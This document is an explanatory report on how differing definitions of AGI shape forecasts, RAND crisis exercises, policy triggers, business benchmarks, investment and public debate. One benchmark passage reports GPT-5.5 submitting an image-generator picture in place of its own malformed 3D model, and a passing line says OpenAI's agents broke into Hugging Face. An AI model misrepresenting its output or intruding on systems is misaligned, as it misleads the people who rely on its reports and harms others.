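Under a looser definition, AGI could already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Of these researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and each of these surveys asked different people, so the definition can't explain all of the difference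 from 2050. Still, a government could find a respectable forecast to support almost any date it wanted.

A panel's opinion can also serve as the criterion for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when most of its panellists agree that it has. This criterion is flexible, but the results are easy to misread. In another question, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of the panel and the probability of the scenario can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer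 would still be 23%, but they would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

Narrower questions avoid most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, and METR's measurements will show within a few years which group was closest.

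Answers to precise questions can reveal an apparent inconsistency before the questions resolve. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, the figure doubles about every seven months and reaches eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' date for eight hours was 2030, so either they expect progress to slow or they hadn't compared their two answers. A planner could ask them which. But the question concerns only software, so a health ministry would learn little about hospitals from the answer.

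### A crisis exercise with an AGI claim in it

Forecasts show how much the definition of AGI can change its expected arrival date. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of whether the definition also changes what people would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants discussed an emergency with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a response to the US president.

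The participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold, claimed that this was AGI and asked the government for direct support. They had to judge a company's announcement much as the public did in September 2026, but with a foreign rival to consider and very little time.

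Rich Girven of RAND writes that the wider series has involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. By his count, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, and players had spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at about 13 people per session. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a related exercise about a robot insurgency, in which participants played the most senior members of the National Security Council.

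In Two Moonshots, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, and Predd and colleagues report that this judgement relied on how each participant defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Recommendations also depended on participants' values. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

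RAND did not randomly assign definitions to participants in this exercise, so the definitions may not have caused the recommendations. Participants who already favoured an aggressive policy may have been inclined to think of AGI as a decisive weapon. To test whether the definition affects the recommendation, RAND would have to give randomly chosen groups the same crisis with different definitions and compare their advice. Sarma and colleagues later wrote that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available, which is a stronger claim than any in the summary by Predd and colleagues.

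The exercise is still useful evidence of what officials would want to know. Participants asked for the ability to check technical claims about AI and to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. An agreed definition would help them check technical claims if it came with a test. It wouldn't help them assess the advantage of being first, because people who agree that a system is AGI can still disagree about whether a rival could copy it in six months.

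A later exercise in the series, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), used a scenario called Viral Uplift, which centred on a single dangerous ability in biology and needed no claim of AGI. The resulting proposals include better biological surveillance, early warning systems and monitoring of how the ability spreads, all of which a health or intelligence agency could begin to fund. Some of the difference comes from the design, since a scenario about a virus will produce advice about viruses. But the difference still suggests that officials can prepare more concretely for a named ability than for AGI.

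### Matching each policy to a stage

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. It found broad agreement that the risks of advanced AI don't depend on a single milestone. Participants thought the risks would grow as systems became more capable and autonomous. Officials therefore still have to decide when to act.

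Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that an AI forecast might describe. Capability begins when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or international relations become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

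The time between stages is uncertain. It could be decades if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but Sarma and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

They then match policies to stages:

| Policy | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
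| Research, infrastructure and training | Nothing, because the work should continue whatever the forecast | Stopping and restarting is expensive, and talent takes years to develop |
| Support for workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can adjust their help as the effects appear |

This arrangement makes the 69-year gap much less important because the security agency and the labour ministry don't depend on each other's definitions. The agency can plan without knowing when machines will be able to do every job, and the ministry doesn't need to know when the first such machine will exist in a laboratory.

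Sarma and colleagues take seriously the objection that too much precaution wastes money, favours large companies that can afford to comply and discourages research without anyone noticing the loss. To limit the harm from preparing for the wrong date, they distinguish between investments that make sense on any timeline, such as officials who can evaluate AI systems, and policies that make sense only on some. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near future makes sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. A government that adopts either policy should state its assumption about timing and what would change its mind.

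Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away if AI systems can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. They define neither of these observable triggers in terms of AGI. They still use a definition of AGI, close to the one in OpenAI's Charter, to explain what they are forecasting, but no policy in their scheme depends on anyone declaring that a system meets it.

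### How good the triggers are

The four tests from the start apply to these triggers as well as to AGI. Observed job losses, which Sarma and colleagues would use for labour policy, make a useful comparison:

| Test | Software projects of several weeks | Over half of AI research automated | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe it? | Yes, once they have access to the model | Only with the companies' records | Yes, but not always the cause |
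| Does it track the consequence? | Fairly well for cyberattacks and AI progress, poorly for most occupations | Well for the speed of AI progress | Directly |
| Does it come in time? | Probably, unless the company keeps the model private | Yes, if companies report it promptly | Too late for slow reforms |
| Is it hard to manipulate? | Yes, if the testers keep the tasks secret | No, because companies choose what to count | Mostly |

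The software trigger does best overall, but it isn't ready to use. Planners would have to decide how many weeks the projects should last, how often the AI must succeed and how much help it may have. They would also need a better test, because METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and a two-week project takes a person about 80 hours. The length of task that AI can handle would grow from 16 hours to 80 in about 16 months if it doubled every seven months, or in about nine months if it doubled every four.

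Building the longer test would be slow and expensive. Timing even one person on each of 20 three-week projects would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work. A government that wanted this warning would need to start funding the test well before any model could pass it.

The research trigger depends on what one counts. If AI wrote 90% of a laboratory's code, ran 60% of its experiments and chose 10% of all its experiments, the laboratory could truthfully report being above or below the threshold. Researchers similarly disagree about AI that improves itself with little human help. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said it already existed, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away.

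A company could also choose the measure that makes automation look high to attract investors, or low to avoid regulation. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be reluctant to share these numbers at all. They recommend standard measurements, perhaps through an industry agreement, because they expect outsiders' guesses to be much less reliable. Until such a standard exists, this trigger has much the same weakness as a company's announcement of AGI.

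Job losses have the opposite problem. Suppose a government needs four years to build a better unemployment insurance system, and AI displaces most of the affected workers within three. If the government starts when the losses show up in official statistics, it finishes a year after most of those workers have lost their jobs. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build the system early and use the statistics only to decide when to switch it on. That is sensible, but governments would still need a forecast to decide whether to build the system, and building it is the expensive part.

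The report contains some tension about what should happen when AI reaches a trigger. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and that none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. They prefer continuous assessment, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

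The two positions are compatible if a trigger only requires a government to reconsider its plans. Events since the report support frequent reviews. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and by September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. This change took place within months, so an annual review could have missed it.

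But an obligation to reconsider is easy to ignore, as happened with the exams and benchmarks. A government could commit to making a decision without committing in advance to a particular response. For instance, once independent testers confirmed that a model had completed a project of several weeks, a named agency could have 60 days to publish which of its plans it would change and why.

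## What businesses need to know instead of, or besides, whether AGI has arrived

Companies also have to choose what would make them change their plans, though many of their decisions are easier to reverse than a government's. A firm can cancel a disappointing AI subscription within months, but it can't easily get out of a fifteen-year office lease or revive a graduate training scheme it closed five years ago. A definition of AGI adds little to the decision about the subscription, because the firm can try the software on its own work. It might help with the lease and the training scheme, because nobody can yet test the software that will be available in 2036.

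### Why an average misleads a buyer

Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle claims in ten steps. The system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them, but only 60% of the time at noticing when a customer's story contradicts the repair bill. Its average is 95%, which sounds almost ready. But a claim comes out right only if every step does, and if failures are independent the chance of that is:

0.99⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 0.55

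The assumption of independence makes little difference here. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 60% of claims would come out right, and if they never overlapped, 51% would.

A person who checks the weak step and corrects a share d of its errors raises that step's success rate to 0.60 + 0.40d. The effect on the whole process depends on where the person works and how many errors they catch:

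| Steps a person checks | Share of errors corrected | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55% |
| All nine strong steps | 90% | 59% |
| The weak step | 50% | 73% |
| The weak step | 90% | 88% |

One good check on the weak step helps the insurer far more than checks on the other nine. If each check costs €20 and an uncorrected error costs €200, a check that catches 90% of errors pays for itself only where the AI fails more than about 11% of the time (20 ÷ 180). The insurer should therefore check only the weak step. To identify that step, it needs the ten separate success rates, which it can't work out from the 95% average or from an announcement of AGI.

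### The jagged frontier

The insurer also has to find the weak step, and its checker has to notice the errors. An experiment with staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests that both are hard even for experts. The resulting paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the irregular boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks that seem similarly difficult but where it makes their work worse. The paper first appeared as a working paper and came out in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026).

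The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short course on using it. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier exercise gained the most.

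The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. The course may have made people trust the AI too much, though the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is fairly weak.

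Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness. The consultants with AI scored higher, even those who had chosen the wrong brand. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human check, because well-written mistakes may be harder to catch. If the insurer's checker caught 30% of errors instead of 90% for this reason, the share of claims handled correctly would fall from 88% to 66%.

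The experiment included only one task unsuited to GPT-4, which the researchers and BCG had designed and pretested so that the model would go wrong without careful guidance. The result therefore shows that AI can make experts worse at their own work, but not how often this happens. A 2026 model might well choose the right brand. Companies still have to find out which tasks current AI can do well, and they have reason to run trials before relying on anyone's intuition, because the consultants had difficulty judging this on familiar work.

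### Two tests of paid work

Published tests could save a company some of this effort, but two that both claim to measure economically valuable work give very different impressions of the same model. On GDPval, which OpenAI created, GPT-5.5 produced work that matched or beat a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. On the Remote Labor Index, it did so on 6.3% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Center, a research nonprofit, developed the index with Scale Labs.)

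Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compared how the tests work:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | 240 projects that freelancers had already done for clients | 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote for the test, covering 44 occupations |
| Typical output | 3D models, videos, music and designs | Documents and spreadsheets |
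| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| How people judge the result | Whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's | Whether it is better than, equal to or worse than the professional's |

The scoring rules are similar, so they can't explain much of the gap. Brand and Burnham suggested two other explanations, the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and AI's general weakness with images and sound. The newer results favour the second. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the long ones. They could finish some digital art and code in minutes when a person would need hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. An architect and an insurance clerk should therefore draw different conclusions about GPT-5.5, and the average of the two scores would be of little use to either.

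The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Part of the rise may come from a better set-up, because the Center gave the newer models a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

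That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, while the original clients had paid freelancers an average of about $600. A client who always tried Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would spend up to $150 + 0.842 × $600, or $655 per project, plus the time needed to inspect the AI's work. That could cost more than hiring a freelancer every time. Most of the saving comes from knowing which projects to give the AI. If the client knew that Fable 5 succeeded on 60% of projects of one type, for example, trying it first on those would cost at most $390 per project, plus inspection time.

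Inspecting AI's work is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in professional software, the kind of work current AI does badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a buyer could use one to choose between products, but not to decide whether the best product is good enough.

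Even choosing the newest model can be a mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. But Astra scored higher on Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows, by 69% to 60%. A firm that moved all its office work to Astra because OpenAI's president believed it was AGI might have improved its workflows but made some of its reports slightly worse.

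High scores on these tests wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs either. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with a fixed brief, and the AI can't ask the client what they meant or respond to feedback. They expect workers whose tasks AI can do to spend more time delegating and checking.

### From more output to more profit

Many firms have moved past trials. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

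The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6% from 2025 to 2026. This is some evidence that the amounts didn't grow much either, since the first share counts a firm the same whether it earned a little from AI or a lot. All of these figures are respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if firms conclude that they have the tools but need help to profit from them.

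Software development shows where some of the gains may go. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools shrank at each stage of the work:

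| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Recorded changes to the code ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of weak links. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and a person who receives three times as much code can't read it three times as fast. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other.

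A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1 and with equal weight:

output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

(The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.) If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI doubles the code, and by only 26% even when AI produces unlimited code. A manager in this position would gain more from faster reviews than from a better coding model, unless the better model also wrote code that needed less review.

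Demirer and colleagues found a general increase in new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the apps' total use during their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the value. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. Those savings would not appear in an app store. Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the study's percentages may not apply to accounting or law.

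Almost three-quarters of McKinsey's most successful respondents reported fundamentally redesigning workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group had only 92 respondents, and their firms may have had more money and better managers to begin with. But the result fits the evidence from GitHub, because a company that speeds up one step without changing the next mostly creates a backlog.

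### Choices that last ten years

A firm can't tell from any of these measurements whether to train an accountant who will still be working in 2045. Suppose training costs €100,000 over three years, after which the accountant brings in an extra €30,000 a year. The firm loses €40,000 if AI takes over the job five years after the training starts, but gains €170,000 if it takes twelve years. The training is worthwhile unless the firm thinks the chance of the earlier date is above 81% (170 ÷ 210).

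The firm can therefore make a sensible choice with a rough forecast. It should train the accountant whether it puts the chance of early automation at 30% or 60%. But it needs some view of when AI could do most of the job. It can't get that by adding up the job's current tasks, because the job will change and nobody has a test for what it will involve in 2036.

Extending the trend in scores on a current test doesn't help much. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index kept rising by the same number of points per month, it would reach 90% in early 2030. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two results, it would reach 90% in late 2027. Both projections fit the data equally well, and even a score of 90% wouldn't show how much of an accountant's job the test represents.

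The best business case for a general milestone is that a company can't commission a forecast for every job, but it can use published forecasts of when AI will be able to do most office work, provided it checks how they define this, since the dates differ by decades depending on the definition. A single date is also a better summary if AI improves at most tasks together. Mertens and colleagues found such broad, gradual progress in text-based work, but the gap between AI's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index suggests that a design studio and a law firm may need different dates.

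The milestone should take cost into account as well as ability. An employer has a reason to replace a clerk when AI does the clerk's work acceptably for less money, even after counting the cost of supervision. This could happen long before AI matches the best clerk. It could also happen later than one would expect from test results, if errors are expensive and someone has to check all the work.

Recent experience is a reason not to act on such forecasts too early. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, but 39% expected reductions in the next year. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. But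 the count relies on the companies' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

A firm that is unsure can pay for flexibility. A five-year lease usually costs more per year than a fifteen-year one, but it lets the firm leave sooner. The firm could also train fewer accountants and teach them more of the work AI does badly. This would help if AI stays uneven and people remain valuable wherever it is weak, but it would help less if AI becomes more even and replaces whole jobs, as the Google DeepMind researchers behind the jaggedness index suspect it might.

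### What consultancies tell executives

Business advisers disagree about what AGI is, so executives won't find a ready-made milestone. In an article for chief executives, BCG defines AGI as technology with "virtuoso-level depth and competence" across the full breadth of human capabilities, notes that some people call this superintelligence, and concludes that it doesn't exist. Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* sets a much lower starting point. It describes four stages of AGI, the first of which does supervised work in one domain. The second, "independent" AGI, works across related domains with little oversight, and the third, "strategic" AGI, runs long projects and may found businesses. Only the fourth is superintelligent. The post presents AGI as still to come, but after Astra's release Forrester declared that it had arrived.

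| | BCG | Forrester |
|---|---|---|
| How would AGI arrive? | Perhaps only with a new kind of AI, at an uncertain date | Gradually, in stages |
| Can a company prepare for it? | No | Yes, by tracking its progress through the stages |
| What should executives do? | Plan for AI that stays uneven | Start planning for AGI now |

Forrester and BCG disagree less than they appear to, because they apply the term AGI to opposite ends of the same scale. Forrester calls the effects of its superintelligent stage "pure speculation" and advises clients not to focus on it, and BCG takes a similar view of what it calls AGI. Both tell executives to prepare for AI that is powerful but limited.

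Each definition also suits the business of the company that wrote it. BCG sells help with reorganising companies, and its article concludes that if AI stays uneven, firms will compete on change management, skills, incentives and culture. Forrester sells research, and a milestone that arrives in stages gives clients a reason to keep buying updates. Its post advertises a longer report on AGI and a talk at the company's conference. Their advice may still be good, but neither company would gain much from telling clients to ignore the subject.

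BCG supports its advice with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that when you can't know the truth, you should choose the option with the best possible outcome. If AGI makes all knowledge work obsolete, no plan will save the company, so planning can only help if AI stays uneven.

The argument works only if those are the only two possibilities. BCG defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the best human at every cognitive task, which excludes AI that does most office work about as well as an ordinary employee and more cheaply. Such AI could disrupt a company just as badly, but the company could prepare for it by borrowing less, signing shorter leases or moving into work that customers want from a person. Even in BCG's extreme case, a firm with no debt would probably last longer than one that had just borrowed to build a new headquarters.

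BCG asks whether a company could buy the system at all, a practical question that definitions of AGI leave out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, though it later reversed the order. The same month it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and the most capable version went at first to only about 20 partners that the government had vetted. A German manufacturer that had redesigned its factories around one of those models would have needed a second supplier much more than it needed to know whether the model was AGI.

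Forrester's second stage is probably the more useful of the two milestones for a ten-year plan, because software that can run related parts of a business with little supervision would change how many people a department needs. But Forrester doesn't quantify "minimal oversight". A company that wanted to use this milestone would have to set its own threshold, such as AI completing 95% of a department's cases for a month with one supervisor instead of ten, and then test the AI on its own cases.

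## Who bears the cost of a vague definition

A company can set its own threshold and test an AI system on its own cases, but savers, students and voters usually can't. They have to guess what other people mean when they say that AGI is coming or has arrived, and a wrong guess could lose them money or waste years of training. Researchers have measured some of the confusion, but the claim that it causes large losses is based mostly on argument.

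### Investors

Investors can lose money by taking the odds from one definition of AGI and the rewards from another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 60% chance of building AI that is competent at office work, which would be worth $100 billion. It also has a 5% chance of going further and building AI that can do almost any job, which would be worth $5 trillion. The company's expected value is:

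0.55 × $100 billion + 0.05 × $5,000 billion = $305 billion

If the company calls the office system AGI, it can truthfully claim a 60% chance of building AGI. Investors who think AGI means the more powerful system would value the company at 60% of $5 trillion, or $3 trillion, which is almost ten times too much.

Company filings don't always clear up the vagueness for investors. Amazon redacted the definition of one event that would oblige it to invest more in OpenAI, so its shareholders can't tell whether that event is related to AGI. Anthropic names "existential risk to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Investors can't tell from that phrase alone how likely the company is to build a system powerful enough to pose such a risk.

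Investors reacted quietly to Huang's announcement, which suggests they don't buy shares whenever they hear the term AGI. But one day's trading can't show whether years of talk about AGI have made AI companies overpriced.

### Whether vagueness serves companies

Some critics think the confusion benefits the companies that raise the money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Hype about a narrow product, such as a new kind of insulin, is hard to revive once the product has failed. A company that promises AGI can reinterpret its promise, so nobody can show that the promise has failed.

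Belsunces Gonçalves counts investors among those who gain from this uncertainty. Some investors can still lose money. An early investor can sell at a profit before anyone tests the promise, and whoever held the shares when expectations collapsed would then take the loss.

The paper's main financial example is OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, which raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion although AGI had no agreed definition. But OpenAI also had one of the world's most popular products, so the round doesn't show how much of the money it raised because the definition was vague. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and its evidence is documents and public statements.

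In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that claims about AGI are hard to contest because neither the definition nor the timescale is clear. It believes these claims sustain investment in chips and data centres and give governments an excuse not to deal with the AI that already exists. To counter the companies' confidence, AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But that figure also depends on what the researchers meant by AGI.

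AI Now's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1980s American programme that spent $1 billion on general advances in AI and failed to meet its goals. The programme began before the term AGI was popular, so its failure can't show what harm a vague definition of AGI does. It does show one advantage of stating goals, because taxpayers could tell that the programme had missed them.

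A company that benefits from a vague definition may not have intended the vagueness. Vagueness can also harm companies, as Microsoft and OpenAI found when they had to keep renegotiating their contract. A company with a good result often prefers a precise test. OpenAI, for example, was quick to publicise Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Workers and students

Workers and students could lose years if they plan their careers around a vague definition of AGI. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the forecast date was 2042 or 2098, depending on how the question described human-level AI. Someone who was 18 in 2026 would be 34 at the first date and 90 at the second. If a headline reported only the first as the arrival of AGI, that person might abandon a career that would have lasted until retirement. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a good warning.

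The available polls measure worry about AI. YouGov (2026) found in February that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI. Neither result shows that anyone changed their plans because of a claim about AGI. Researchers could test for this effect by randomly assigning students to read forecasts that define AGI differently, then tracking their applications.

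Another problem, according to AI Now, is that predictions of AGI treat workers as people who will be affected by change, when they are also experts on how to introduce AI into their own jobs. Nurses, for example, know things about patient care that an AI developer may not. AI Now also cites a paper in *Nature* that credited an automated laboratory with discovering more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors. This is a good reason to consult specialists, but the errors could have occurred whatever people called the system.

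### Users

A user who hears that a system has "general" intelligence may trust it with tasks it does badly. In the experiment at BCG, some consultants trusted GPT-4 too much on a task that didn't suit it. But nobody had told them that GPT-4 was AGI, so the experiment doesn't show that the label causes this mistake.

Many people already expect AI to be uneven. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 42% of respondents thought AI was better than professionals at translating languages, 29% at creating software, 20% at diagnosing medical conditions and 11% at conducting therapy. Calling a chatbot "general" probably wouldn't convince most of them that it was a good therapist.

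But knowing roughly which professions AI suits doesn't protect users from errors within a task. A person may sensibly trust AI to translate a menu but miss a mistranslated allergy warning. An experiment could give two groups the same system, describe it to one as "general intelligence" and to the other with a list of its strengths and weaknesses, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts.

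### The public and legislators

The public can't easily debate whether to build AGI if people have different systems in mind, as Toner found even among specialists. An older poll, Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, found that three in five American adults had heard at least something about AGI, but hearing a term is very different from being able to explain it. In *My hobby*, nablatheta reports asking 38 people at the 2024 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, what the letters AGI stood for. Only 63% knew. The sample was small, so the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 48% to 78%, and some of those who didn't know the letters may still have been familiar with the idea.

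Polls that journalists or researchers say are about AGI cover different things. YouGov asked British adults about human-level AI. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* treated a 2023 American poll about superintelligence as a poll about AGI. The expert survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

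| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Human-level AI | 43% thought it would make society worse, 26% better |
| Vox | Superintelligence | 63% wanted regulation to prevent it |
| nablatheta | Superintelligent AI | 75% thought building it was a bad idea, 6% a good one |
| nablatheta | AI that repeatedly improves itself | 69% thought building it was a bad idea, 12% a good one |

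A legislator could cite either 43% or 75% as the share of the public opposed to AGI. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. The last two rows are the best comparison because the same person ran both polls, and opposition to the two kinds of AI differed by only six points. Most people in those polls opposed both kinds, so a politician could learn of this opposition without a perfect definition.

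People may also be thinking of AGI when a survey asks about ordinary AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) told respondents to consider existing systems but suggests, without having tested it, that some imagined a more autonomous general intelligence. If so, a government could respond to the survey by regulating products that people weren't worried about. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbots were the most common first association with AI, while only 8% of Americans thought first of robots and science fiction, so the misunderstanding may affect a minority. Such mismatches are hard to detect because, as *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) notes in its review of the research, most studies don't define their terms precisely.

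"Superintelligence" now causes a similar problem for legislators. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But President Trump's order applies the term to AI that people already use. A voter might support the ban because they fear a machine far more capable than people, or oppose it because they think it would ban chatbots.

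The order's legal effect is limited. Its text (in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) covers official letters, websites and reports but doesn't require anyone to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that the term was still causing confusion and that some agencies continued to write "AI". These reports document inconsistent language, but no law or vote that changed because of it.

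Legislators also can't count on scientists to agree soon that AGI has been achieved. When the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that it had been, 49% thought it unlikely and 45% thought it likely. Those who thought it unlikely may have doubted that anyone would build AGI by then, or that scientists would agree if someone did.

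### Who controls the definition

A definition can shift costs from one group to another, so it matters who controls it. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit, published in June 2026, that asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the definition. He reaches these answers for three well-known definitions:

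| | OpenAI's Charter | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | An AI company | A large group from many institutions, including AI companies | Researchers at an AI company, with co-authors |
| Who could gain? | OpenAI, by claiming AGI or by delaying it | The authors, professionally, with no documented financial interest in the verdict | The company, through the paper's influence and its ratings of AI systems |
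| Who certifies AGI? | Nobody named | The authors, with their own tests | Nobody beyond the authors |
| Can outsiders verify or appeal? | No | Not yet | No |
| Who may revise it? | OpenAI, with no published procedure | The authors for the tests, but not for the underlying theory | No published procedure |

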